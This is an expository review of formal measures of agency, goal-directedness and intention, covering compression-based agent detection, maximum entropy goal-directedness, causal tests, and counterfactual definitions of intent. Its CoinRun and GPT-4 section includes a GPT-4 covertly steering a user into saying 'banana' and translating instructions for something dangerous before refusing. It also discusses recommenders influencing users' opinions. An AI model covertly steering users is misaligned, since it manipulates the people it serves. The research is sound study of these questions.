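Raising e to the difference between a pair of figures converts them into odds. For the triangle that went straight to a balloon, the difference is 6.85, and e^6.85 is about 940. If agent and device were equally likely beforehand, the odds are now about 940 to 1 in favour of agent.

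For the circling triangle, the device description is much shorter. A tight square loop needs only four rules, one for each direction of travel, and 25 steps of it would take about 18 nats to encode by the formula above. Random guessing would take 34.7 nats, slightly fewer than the agent mixture needed, because none of the four balloons helps to explain movement in circles.

The detour took 66 steps when 36 were enough, yet the agent description was favoured by 11.49 nats, compared with 6.85 for the direct route. Orseau and colleagues explain that this balloon was hard to reach, which made up for the wasted steps. The longer path also gave the evidence more time to accumulate. An agent that wastes steps can therefore get higher odds of being an agent than one that wastes none on a shorter trip, so the odds should not be read as a measure of how efficiently a system pursues its goal.

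When the triangle moved at random, the method gave a probability of 0.92 that it was a device, even though both mixtures predicted its movement worse than guessing would have. Guessing would have had a loss of 138.6 nats, and both mixtures had higher losses. The method assumes that every system is either an agent or a device, so it favours one even when both predict badly.

In another trial the triangle followed the walls. The device mixture explained this behaviour better, since the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" describes what the triangle did. However, the agents in this comparison could have only balloons as goals. The result might have been closer if the list of goals had included "avoid walls", which an observer might say the triangle wanted to do.

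The last trial shows most clearly how much the result depends on the list. The triangle headed for one balloon but turned towards the green one before reaching it. When agents had to keep a single goal throughout, the agent description took 92.14 nats and the device description only 64.49. Orseau and colleagues then let agents change goals, with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. This cut the agent description to 30.30 nats, which overwhelmingly favoured an agent. Allowing changes of goal is reasonable, since people change their minds, but an observer who did not think of it would have concluded that the triangle was a device.

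Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call their definition of agency relative. Their probability measures "how much sense it makes to call the system an agent" rather than a device, given the observer's biases and background knowledge. They had not tested whether it agrees with human judgement, but they suggest doing so.

The 940 to 1 odds compare two sets of descriptions, and both could be false accounts of how the system works. The odds are therefore not the probability that something inside the triangle wants a balloon. In the tutorial on minimum description length, preferring simple models is a strategy for learning from data and doesn't imply that simple models are more likely to be true.

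*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether one can separate agents from non-agents even in principle. It is part of a line of work that tries to define mathematically what it means to treat a system as if it were an agent. In this approach, taking the intentional stance is always optional, and there are generally many ways to interpret the same system as an agent. Orseau and colleagues could reply that they only compare descriptions, but their method still needs someone to decide in advance which descriptions belong on each list.

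### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues' measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares predictions based on the goal with random guessing rather than with the list of devices. The investigator draws a causal model, identifies the variables that might be the system's decisions, and proposes a utility function.

But a utility function does not make predictions by itself. The measure also needs a model of how a system would behave if it pursued the goal with imperfect competence. If the measure assumed that the system always does what is best, a single mistake would have a probability of zero, and the mouse that gets the cheese four times in five would count as infinitely badly predicted.

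To do this, MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of expected utility that a system could achieve. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it, measuring randomness by entropy, the average of −ln p over the system's choices. Choosing this policy adds no assumptions about the system beyond its goal and how well it achieves that goal.

Suppose two equally good paths lead to the cheese. The least committed policy takes each path half the time. If the mouse always takes the left one, the goal does not explain that habit, so the habit does not raise the mouse's measured goal-directedness. A model that included the habit would predict the mouse better, but the improvement would be unrelated to the goal.

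*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) also gives a mathematical argument for choosing the most random policy, using a game in which an opponent chooses the true probabilities, subject only to the known constraints. The prediction with the highest entropy then keeps the expected loss as low as possible, where the loss is the same −ln p. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out a reward function from examples of behaviour, and the maximum causal entropy method does this by treating the demonstrator's poor choices as random mistakes.

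When a system makes several decisions in a row, the relevant measure is causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in each choice, given what the system knew at the time. Gleave and Toyer show that maximising the entropy of the whole course of events would also favour actions with uncertain outcomes. The model system would then appear to seek risk for reasons unrelated to its goal.

Let p be the system's actual policy and let q be one of the least committed policies for the utility function. Each decision contributes ln q(the option chosen) − ln(1/number of options). The MEG score is the sum of these terms over all the decisions, averaged over what the system does under p, for the q that makes this average largest.

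### Working through the mouse

The mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. If its utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, its expected utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6.

For a single decision, the least committed policies all have the same form. The probability of an option is proportional to e^(β × expected utility), where β is a number called the rationality parameter. When β is 0, the policy is random. As β increases, the better option becomes more and more likely. For the mouse, the probability of going towards the cheese is

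e^β / (e^β + e^−β).

The policy that predicts best has the same expected utility as the mouse, 0.6, so this probability must be 0.8. That happens when β = ln 2, because then e^β = 2, e^−β = 1/2, and 2/(2 + 1/2) = 0.8.

The average log probability of the mouse's moves under this policy is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Under random guessing it is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19 nats. This equals the 0.28 bits saved per trial in the coding example, where the message shrank from 1 bit per trial to 0.72. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, β is infinite, the average log probability is 0, and the score is 0.69.

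The score is not proportional to the success rate. The mouse that succeeds 80 per cent of the time gets 28 per cent of the maximum score. One that succeeded 90 per cent of the time would score 0.37, a little over half the maximum.

MEG compares a goal's predictions with random guessing, so the mouse that has only a smell reflex still scores the full 0.69. The measure of Orseau and colleagues would probably give a much less decisive answer because, as with the thermostat, the simple rule ("turn towards the smell") is about as short as the goal ("get the cheese") and predicts the same moves. MEG therefore shows that a goal fits the behaviour well, but not that it fits better than a simple rule would.

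### What the score depends on

Multiplying all the utilities by 2, or adding 10 to each, leaves the score unchanged. The score should not change, because utilities have no natural unit or zero point. When the utilities double, the best-fitting β halves, so the predicted behaviour is the same.

Putting a utility function straight into the formula with β fixed at 1, as researchers often do in inverse reinforcement learning, would make the measure depend on the scale of the utilities. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, the predicted probability of its next move would be 0.88. Doubling the utilities would raise it to 0.98, so the mouse would appear more goal-directed although nothing about it had changed.

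The score also stays the same if the utilities are multiplied by a negative number, which makes getting the cheese the worst outcome. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese therefore scores 0.69 for the utility function that rewards getting it, with a β of minus infinity instead of plus infinity. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that the score reflects how unlikely a policy's performance is to be an accident. Missing the cheese every time is as unlikely by chance as getting it every time.

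They accept that one might prefer to call such a mouse negatively goal-directed. One could give the score a minus sign whenever the system does worse than random, but they leave the sign out for simplicity. The sign is needed to tell whether the mouse is trying to get the cheese, because without it a score of 0.69 could equally well mean that the mouse is trying to avoid the cheese.

The lowest possible score is 0, which a random policy always gets. The highest is the sum of ln(number of options) over all the decisions, which is 0.69 for one choice between two options and 13.9 for ten choices among four. A system reaches the maximum if it follows the only optimal policy, or the only worst one. Larger problems allow higher scores, so a score of 5 is hard to interpret without knowing how many decisions it covers.

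MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence "for a goal-directed policy over a purely random policy". The maximum score is higher for larger problems because they provide more opportunities to see such evidence. This interpretation also explains why a low score does not rule out a goal, since the investigator's variables may just have provided little evidence of one.

Finally, a system scores zero for any outcome it cannot affect. For example, a mouse might go left on rainy days and right on dry ones, so that its movements match the weather perfectly but don't affect it. If utility depends only on the weather, every policy has the same expected utility. The maximum-entropy policy is then to move at random, which predicts the mouse's movements no better than chance. This is one reason to define the score in a causal model.

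### When nobody knows the goal

An investigator often has no particular utility function in mind. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown way. In such cases they take the highest score across a class of utility functions.

This is easy for the mouse and the cheese. Since scale and zero point don't matter, there are only three utility functions to consider. One ranks cheese higher, one ranks no cheese higher, and one ranks them equally. With more outcomes there are many more possible utility functions, so the risk that one fits by chance is greater. If the class includes functions of the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because one can always suppose that the system wanted to do exactly what it did.

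The lectern problem arises here too. Orseau and colleagues address it by giving long descriptions less weight. MacDermott and colleagues let the investigator leave out the actions and consider only their effects, though the score then depends on which effects the investigator includes. Neither solution removes all accidental fits, because a short description of a plausible goal can also cover successes that happened by chance.

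### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. At each step there is a 30 per cent chance that wind will blow the agent one square further up than its move would take it. It receives +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else.

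Each policy received two scores. The first used the true reward, and the second used a small neural network to search for the utility function over squares that best predicted the policy.

In the first experiment, the policies made random moves at rates (ε) from 0.1 to 0.9. As expected, both scores fell as the policies became more random, since very random behaviour does not look like the pursuit of any goal. The score for the true reward was 2.4 at ε = 0.1, 0.50 at ε = 0.4, and below 0.01 from ε = 0.7 onwards. The score for the best utility function found was 26.1 at ε = 0.1, 6.2 at ε = 0.4, and about 0.1 from ε = 0.7 onwards.

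The gap between 2.4 and 26.1 is surprising, because these policies mostly did what was best for the true reward. A likely reason is that MEG assumes mistakes are rarer when they lose more reward. The test policies made their random moves regardless of how much reward they lost, so they were as likely to blunder next to the cliff as in a safe square. The true reward predicts badly when combined with the wrong model of mistakes, and the neural network could find another utility function that compensated. The agents of Orseau and colleagues make mistakes at a fixed rate, so their method might well suit these policies better. A low MEG score for a particular goal can mean that the system has that goal but makes mistakes that don't fit MEG's model.

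In the second experiment, MacDermott and colleagues used only optimal policies and made the goal easier by extending it from one square to two, three and four.

| Squares in the goal | Score for the true reward | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward fell by more than half and then rose slightly. MacDermott and colleagues explain the fall by noting that more policies do well at an easier goal, so success provides "less and less evidence for deliberate optimisation".

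The other score stayed high because the optimal policy always went to the nearest goal squares, even when there were others. A utility function that rewards only those nearest squares is harder to satisfy, and the policy satisfied it just as well, so the score was stronger evidence for a narrower goal than the one the designers had set. That is sensible if the score is evidence about behaviour, but it doesn't mean the policy was optimal only for the narrower goal, since by construction it was also optimal for the wider one.

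### The cost of calculating a score

When the utility function is known, the calculation is fairly simple. A procedure called soft value iteration works backwards from the last decision to find the least committed policy for a given β. The program then raises β if the system achieves more utility than this policy, and lowers it if the system achieves less. There is only one peak, so repeating these steps leads to the right value of β.

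Searching for an unknown utility function is less reliable. Training a neural network can lead to a function that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so the result is only a lower bound. This probably happened in CliffWorld with the one-square goal. The search should have been able to find the true reward, which scored 37.8, but the functions it found scored 34.3 on average.

The method also needs access to the environment, because recordings of a system's behaviour do not show what other policies would have achieved. Researchers can test those policies in a small grid, but doing so could be impractical or unsafe for a system that works on the open internet or in a hospital. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the calculation may become intractable in settings with many variables, and note that their own experiments were small enough to run on a laptop.

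Another limitation is that a score applies only to the situations the system encounters. Two policies that are almost identical except for their first move can have very different scores if that move takes them to different parts of the environment.

Researchers who study language models often use simpler measures. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* had a language model move through grids towards a goal, and measured how often it chose an optimal move, how random its choices were, and how far its policy was from the optimal one. The model did worse in larger grids and in grids with more obstacles. Distance from the goal made a significant difference only in the larger grids. These measures are much easier to calculate than MEG, but they make it hard to tell weak goal-directedness from a lack of ability. A model that does worse in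 a large grid may be as directed towards the goal as it was in a small one.

An even simpler measure is an AI system's time horizon, which leaves out goals and so doesn't require a definition of them. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes it as the greatest task difficulty at which the system still succeeds about half the time. It tracks how capable the system is of acting on its own. According to the paper, mathematicians still need to define "goal" precisely enough for people to measure whether an AI system has goals and what they are.

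## Defining agents and intentions by causal tests

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) criticises the compression measure of Orseau and colleagues for considering only what a system actually does. A system that does the best possible thing by accident, such as a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, may therefore count as an agent. The same criticism applies to MEG. If an investigator treated the rock's size as a choice among 100 sizes, only one of which would block the pipe, the rock would get the maximum score of ln 100, or 4.6 nats.

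Kenton and colleagues also object that some policies are too simple to compress. If a system makes a single choice between two options, its policy already has a very short description, which mentioning a goal can't shorten. This objection is less damaging because Orseau and colleagues compress the record of what a system does, which grows the longer someone observes it. But a simple rule would usually fit the longer record about as well as a goal would, so observing for longer might not help.

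Kenton and colleagues instead define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if its customers became more sensitive to price and the firm knew it. The rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. They present this definition as a more precise version of Dennett's idea that agents are moved by reasons.

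### The mouse on the ice

Their main example is another mouse, which starts in the middle of three squares in a row and chooses to go left or right. The squares are icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Unlike the mouse in the earlier grid, this one chooses without knowing where the cheese is.

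A mouse that goes right can get the cheese in two ways. Either it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or it slips and the cheese is on the left. The probability of success is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

For a mouse that goes left, it is

0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30.

If the experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left nine times in ten, so that q = 0.1, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that wants the cheese and knows about the change will go left. They also swap if q stays at 0.9 but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse ends up on the side it didn't choose three times in four. If the experimenter makes both changes, going right is best again. If a mouse got all of these cases right, luck would be an unlikely explanation.

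Smaller changes reveal much less. At q = 0.6, going right still succeeds with probability 0.55 and going left with 0.45, so even a perfect agent would keep going right. An experimenter who tried only changes this small would wrongly conclude that the mouse was like the rock.

Kenton and colleagues describe such experiments by adding a second kind of variable to the causal model. The ordinary variables are the mouse's move, its final position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable, which specifies how it depends on its causes. The mechanism for the final position is the probability of slipping, the mechanism for getting the cheese is where the cheese usually is, and the mechanism for the move is the mouse's decision rule.

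The difference matters most when the mouse plays many rounds and learns from them. Moving the cheese for every round intervenes on a mechanism, and the mouse can learn about the change and adapt its decision rule. Putting the mouse on the left in a single round intervenes on an ordinary variable, and the mouse has no chance to adapt its rule. If changing the usual place of the cheese changes the decision rule, the model has an arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the decision's mechanism. The rock has no decision rule that would respond to a wider pipe, so its model has no such arrow.

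### Finding out what the mouse wants

The mouse adapts to how slippery the ice is as well as to where the cheese is, but presumably it doesn't care about ice for its own sake. To check, the experimenter can make the mouse equally likely to get cheese wherever it ends up. A mouse that wants only cheese will then stop responding to changes in the ice, while one that likes the right-hand square for its own sake would keep responding.

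Another check is to cut the mouse's move off from all its effects. If the move was a decision made for the sake of the cheese, it should no longer depend on where the cheese usually is. If it still does, something other than the effects of moving must explain the dependence.

This improves on MEG in one respect, because nobody has to propose a utility function or decide beforehand which variable is the decision. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right decisions and goals if five assumptions hold. The most demanding is that every agent maximises its expected utility whatever the experimenter changes. The experimenter must also be able to make each variable depend on its causes in any way, and the agents must be able to respond to those changes.

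Real animals don't meet these conditions. A mouse might want the cheese but learn slowly, or fail to notice that the cheese has moved. A failure to adapt is therefore weak evidence against a goal unless the experimenter knows the mouse could tell what had changed. The procedure also has trouble with shared goals. When a person and a robot assistant pursue the same goal, it assigns all their decisions to a single agent.

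The definition has some practical use even as a thought experiment. Everitt and colleagues had proposed a content recommender that would maximise the clicks predicted by a model of each user, rather than the user's actual clicks. The recommender would then supposedly have no incentive to change people's opinions to make them click more. Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on where the model comes from. If the designers fitted it to data on past users, its predictions would reflect how people react to recommendations. If people reacted differently, the predictions would change, and so would the recommender's policy. By the causal test, the recommender would therefore be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

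### Thermostats and trained policies

If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room gets cold, making the room colder. The thermostat does not adapt, so by this definition it is not an agent. But if its designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

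They draw the same conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its policy according to the rewards it receives. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so the training process counts as an agent. The finished policy usually doesn't, because developers freeze it after training, so it can no longer adapt.

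The same reasoning distinguishes the mouse that has only a smell reflex from one that can learn, although both get the same MEG score in the original grid. If the experimenter rearranged the grid so that turning left led to the right-hand square, the first mouse would keep turning towards the smell and missing the cheese, while the second would learn to turn the other way. This is progress, but it does not show that the second mouse represents having the cheese, because it might only be repeating actions that were followed by food in the past.

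Kenton and colleagues consider it important that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. This explains why a thermostat looks purposeful, but it helps less with intention. An engineer can intend a room to be warm, whereas few people would say that evolution intended a mouse to find cheese, even though evolution gave the mouse its reflex.

The verdict on frozen policies also depends on what counts as adapting. An engineer could add a sensor to the thermostat that detects whether the heater heats or cools, and a rule that reverses the switch when the heater cools. This thermostat would cope with the rewiring without any change to its rule, which covered both cases from the start. One could say that the thermostat adapts, or that it applies a fixed rule to a new input.

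### How much depends on the choice of model

MacDermott and colleagues similarly object that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. They illustrate the problem with their own example of a mouse in a grid. The procedure finds no agent if the investigator draws the model with only ordinary variables, but it finds one if the investigator relabels some of them as mechanisms, even though the causal relationships are essentially the same. Relabelling the variables does not change the MEG score.

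"Measuring Goal-Directedness" also objects that the causal test gives only a yes or a no, whereas Dennett's view suggests that goal-directedness comes in degrees, and that the test would be hard to run on a real system. But the paper concedes that interventions could remedy a limitation of its own measure, MEG, which considers only the situations a system actually encounters. A goal that fits the system's behaviour in those situations by coincidence should stop predicting it when the situation changes, while the system's true goal should continue to predict it. The paper leaves combining the two methods to future work.

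The results also depend on which variables the investigator includes. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct. With all three in the model, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the goal. If the investigator leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the investigator leaves out only the readings, the goal becomes producing a certain kind of thermometer.

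These answers are compatible, since someone did choose a blueprint to get a thermometer that reads correctly. Other cases are more troubling. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) claims that two choices of variables can both be plausible even though only one reveals an agent. It concludes that agency is always relative to a frame of reference, which includes where one draws the boundary between a system and its surroundings.

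Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, in *The structure of intentional action*, likewise call the ascription of goals by this method observer-relative. They propose to do without goals and look for actions that are hard to predict from events at the time, that go ahead despite distractions, and that fit the system's own past actions. No single event should predict such an action, but the surroundings as a whole should help predict it. They have not yet tested the proposal, and they admit that it still requires someone to separate the action from its environment.

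As with Dennett's stances, the investigator chooses the model, but the system's behaviour determines how well the evidence supports it. A report that a system is an agent is still incomplete unless it lists the variables used.

### From agents to intended outcomes

Knowing that something is an agent does not tell us which effects of its actions it intends. A person who drives to work uses petrol and warms the engine, but usually intends only to get there. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) define intention counterfactually in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action been unable to affect that outcome.

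One causal test of intention works out what the agent would have done by assuming that it maximises expected utility, given its utility function and the probabilities it assigns to different causal models of its situation. The test fixes the outcome in question at the value the action would have produced, then checks whether some alternative action becomes at least as good.

Whether an outcome counts as intended can depend on which alternative the action is compared with. In one of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He values the money at 5 and impressing her at 3, and working costs him 1, so the job is worth 7 to him. Compared with not working, he intends both benefits, because without the job he would need both to be at least as well off. But suppose everyone expected him to take another job with the same pay that would please his parents, which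 he values at 2. Compared with that job, he intends only to impress his girlfriend, since he would have got the money anyway.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner distinguish an intention to affect something from an intention to bring about a particular result. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient survives, but if the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death. To capture this, they require an intended result to be the best of those the agent thinks possible.

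Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention depends on how finely the model divides events. Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone pulls a lever that sends it round a loop, where it hits one man and stops. If hitting the man and his death are separate variables in the model, the person counts as intending to hit him but not to kill him. If they are one variable, the person counts as intending to kill him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using the second model when the person cannot even imagine hitting the man without killing him. This is sensible, but what the person can imagine is a fact about their mind.

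### How Ward and colleagues define intention

Ward and colleagues start from the same idea: an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good for it if that action were also guaranteed to cause the outcome. For example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if he could have the money without it. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

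This is what lawyers call direct intent. Some legal systems also treat the nearly certain side effects of an action as intended, such as the deaths of passengers when someone blows up a plane for the insurance. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) applies Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition to a case of a bomb on a plane and tries to widen it to cover such effects. Under the narrower definition, Bob might still be to blame for the car's destruction, but not because he intended it.

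The simple test fails when someone acts for several reasons. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list. Suppose each of the three benefits is worth 4 to her, the mailing list is worth nothing, and the donation costs her 5, so donating is worth 12 − 5 = 7. If she were guaranteed one of the benefits whether or not she donated, not donating would be worth only 4. She would still donate, so by the simple test she intends none of the three.

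The remedy, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also use, is to look for the smallest sets of outcomes that would make the alternative as good as donating. If Alice could have any two of the benefits without donating, she would get 8 and keep her money. Each benefit belongs to such a pair, so she intends all three. The newsletter is in none of the smallest sets, because one can always leave it out.

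Ward and colleagues disagree with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's requirement that an intended result be the best one possible. For example, a recommender might show videos to keep a user watching. The best possible outcome for the recommender is that the user falls asleep with the app running, which sometimes happens, but the recommender has no influence over when. Under the older definition, the recommender intends the user to watch only when the user is asleep. It does not intend the watching that its own choices produce, because that is not the best possible outcome.

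Ward and colleagues drop the requirement and define intention separately for each set of circumstances. Under their definition, the recommender intends the user to watch when its choice of video causes the user to watch, but not when the user would have left the app running anyway. They prove that an agent can intend to cause an outcome only if its decision is a cause of that outcome in its own model of the world. This is an improvement, since people don't usually intend things they believe they can't affect.

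The phrase "its own model" matters because what an agent intends depends on what it believes. In an example that goes back to the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to murder him. He gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he did not know the pedestrian was his uncle.

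The definition also covers means. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because if it were sure to have them anyway, it could skip that step. But the rule about smallest sets can give an odd answer when someone values both the means and the end. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who studies for an exam to get good grades, which will get her a job. Studying lowers her utility by 1, and the grades and the job each raise it by 10. If she were sure of the grades, the job would follow, and she would have no reason to study, so the grades form a smallest set by themselves. The job doesn't, because the job without the grades would give her only 10, compared with 19 if she studies, so under the definition she doesn't intend to get the job.

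Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid this result by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment the student gets from her grades. Ward and colleagues' definition has the same rule about smallest sets, so it seems to need the same repair. Whether the student intends to get the job would then depend on whether the investigator included that variable.

### Inferring intention from behaviour

An investigator must know the agent's utility function and its model of the world to apply this definition directly. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a second definition, behavioural intention, which requires neither. A system behaviourally intends an outcome if it changes its policy when that outcome is guaranteed. As before, the outcome may belong to a larger set of guaranteed outcomes, as long as guaranteeing any smaller set would not also change the policy. An observer could give Bob the insurance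 money in advance and see whether he still burns down the garage.

They prove that the two definitions agree under two conditions:

1. The system is robustly optimal. Whatever anyone changes in its environment, it adopts a policy that maximises its expected utility.
2. The system departs from a baseline policy only when doing so gives it strictly more utility.

Bob's case illustrates the proof, with leaving the garage alone as the baseline. Suppose first that he burns the garage but would not if the money were guaranteed. If he did not intend to get the money, then by definition burning the garage would be better than leaving it alone with the money guaranteed. The guarantee would not make burning any worse, because burning would bring him the money anyway. An optimal agent would therefore still burn the garage with the guarantee in place. Bob would not, so he must intend to get the money.

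Now suppose that Bob did intend to get the money. Once the money is guaranteed, leaving the garage alone is at least as good as burning it. If leaving it alone is better, the first condition means that he will not burn it. If the two are equally good, an optimal agent could do either, so we need the second condition, that Bob will not burn down his garage unless he gains something by it.

The proof is valid, but the theorem assumes much of what a sceptic about machine intentions would question. It starts from an agent with a utility function and a model of the world, and shows that the agent's behaviour reveals which outcomes the agent intends. It does not show that a system whose behaviour changes in the right way has beliefs or aims.

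Robust optimality also requires the agent to act optimally in the actual world, whatever changes. This excludes agents like Louis, who has false beliefs about who is on the road, and the mouse that goes to the cheese four times in five. It probably excludes every animal and person too. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that without these conditions their behavioural definition could ascribe intentions to a very broad range of systems. They consider the definition more appropriate the better a system fits the model of a rational agent, a view close to Dennett's.

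Another difficulty is that "subjective intention" is less subjective than it sounds, because Ward and colleagues define it by comparing expected utilities. The comparison gives the same result whether the system represents those utilities internally or only behaves as though it did, so the theorem holds in both cases. Interpretivists would see no problem with this, but someone who thinks that intending requires a represented goal would say that the theorem connects two behavioural notions.

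### CoinRun and GPT-4

Ward and colleagues first applied the test to programs trained to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player runs to the right, avoids obstacles and collects a coin. In the standard game, the coin is always at the far right end of the level. Langosco and colleagues had trained a program on this version and then moved the coin. Even when they put it directly in front of the character, the character continued to the end of the level.

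This program behaved the same way when it was guaranteed the coin, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it had not intended to get the coin. Another program, trained on levels with the coin in many different places, no longer headed for the end of the level when the coin was directly in front of it, so by their test it did intend to get the coin. They note that a full test would require checking every set of outcomes that includes the coin, which is not feasible. The first program's behaviour establishes that the coin alone was not a sufficient reason for going to the end.

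The experiment was a good way to separate two goals that could not be distinguished in the original levels. But the second program probably did not change its policy. If its policy was frozen after training, as Kenton and colleagues say is usual, it was applying the same rule to a different picture on the screen. By their standard, neither program was an agent during the test. If responding differently to a different picture is enough for intention, a thermostat should pass the test too, since it stays off when someone guarantees that the room will be warm. The test needs a way to distinguish a change of policy from a change of input, which the CoinRun example doesn't provide.

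The next tests used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. Ward and colleagues argued that it came close enough to robust optimality for their theorem to apply approximately, because it could adapt to changes described in its prompt across a wide range of tasks. They counted a difference in the meaning of its replies as a change of policy.

In one case, a user wrote that they might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When Ward and colleagues added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, with a warning about allergies. They took this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek medical attention.

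In another experiment, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It agreed that a banana was a good choice if the user had already mentioned one, but kept hinting if the user mentioned an apple. The apple case makes this the more convincing test, because it shows that GPT-4 was not just reacting to any mention of fruit. In a further version, where the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 steered the user first towards "monkey" and then towards "banana".

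The test gave a strange result when a user asked GPT-4 for an English translation of French instructions for making something dangerous. GPT-4 translated them, but it refused when the researchers added a sentence in which the user claimed to know how to make it already. Guaranteeing that the user had the knowledge changed GPT-4's behaviour, so on a naive reading of the definition, GPT-4 had intended the user to acquire that knowledge.

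Ward and colleagues give two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised the purpose of the instructions until the added sentence stated it. In that case it was like Louis, who did not know who the pedestrian was, and it did not intend to instruct the user. Or it may have known the purpose all along, and the added sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. They allow that in this second case it may have intended to instruct the user.

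On either explanation, the added sentence did more than guarantee the outcome. This is a general problem with such tests of language models, because the experimenter usually guarantees an outcome by telling the model about it, and the same words may change how the model interprets the situation. The experimenter could check for this by having the user name the dangerous item but say they did not know how to make it. If the model also refused then, the guarantee would not explain the change. The aspirin test would benefit from a similar comparison, since mentioning an ambulance also changes which advice is useful.

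Ward and colleagues do not claim that any of these tests detects a mental state, and they explicitly distinguish the intention with which an agent acts, as they define it, from intentional mental states. They cite a theorem by Richens and Everitt that connects robust behaviour with an internal model of the world. But having a model of how users come to say "banana" is not the same as aiming to make one say it, and GPT-4's replies show only that it stopped hinting once somebody had said the word.

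## The view that intending requires a represented goal

The measures described so far do not require looking inside the system. This approach to purpose goes back to the Second World War, when engineers were learning to build torpedoes that could chase a ship. The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to define what such a torpedo has in common with a cat chasing a mouse, using only the inputs and outputs of each. Philosophers soon found a problem with their definition, and that problem became one of the main arguments for an inner state.

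### The missing mouse

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, call behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They define a goal as a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation to another object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target behaves purposefully under this definition. A clock does not, although someone designed it for a purpose, because its hands are not moving towards any final condition.

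Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that "may be interpreted" is vague, so they add a mechanism, negative feedback. A machine that follows a moving light detects how far off course it is and turns to reduce the error. If it turns too sharply, it overshoots, turns back too sharply, and swings more and more widely until it misses. They describe the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, who look normal at rest but spill a glass of water as they raise it to their mouths. They conclude that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, and that signals from the goal must direct the behaviour at some point.

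The philosopher Israel Scheffler objected that sometimes there is nothing to send the signals. A cat can crouch for an hour at an empty hole, waiting for a mouse, with no signals from a mouse to guide it. Similarly, alchemists spent their lives looking for the philosopher's stone, which does not exist.

One could reply that the goal is a condition, not an object. A thermostat can work towards 20 degrees in a room that never gets that warm. But a future warm room cannot send signals to the thermostat either. The thermostat compares the present temperature with the setting on its dial, which is part of the thermostat. In 1979 the philosopher Fred Adams proposed that every goal-directed system contains a representation of its goal, which fixes what the goal is even if the system never reaches it. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, objects that simple systems do not seem to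 have literal inner representations. This objection is fair for thermostats but has less force for cats.

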